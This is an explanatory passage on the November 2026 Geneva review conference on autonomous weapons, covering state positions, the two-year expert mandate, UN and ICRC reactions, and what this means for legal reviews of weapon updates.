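The review conference took place in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a relatively short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. ThePrint, carrying an earlier Reuters report, says that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. Others think new rules are needed to close possible gaps in accountability, because the law of war binds states and individuals rather than machines.

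According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the conference compromised by giving government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

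The clauses on revision are therefore not yet binding treaty law. A state that updates an autonomous weapon before the experts finish in 2028 must still follow existing law, including any duty to conduct legal reviews of weapons. But no treaty on autonomous weapons will specify which updates a person must approve.
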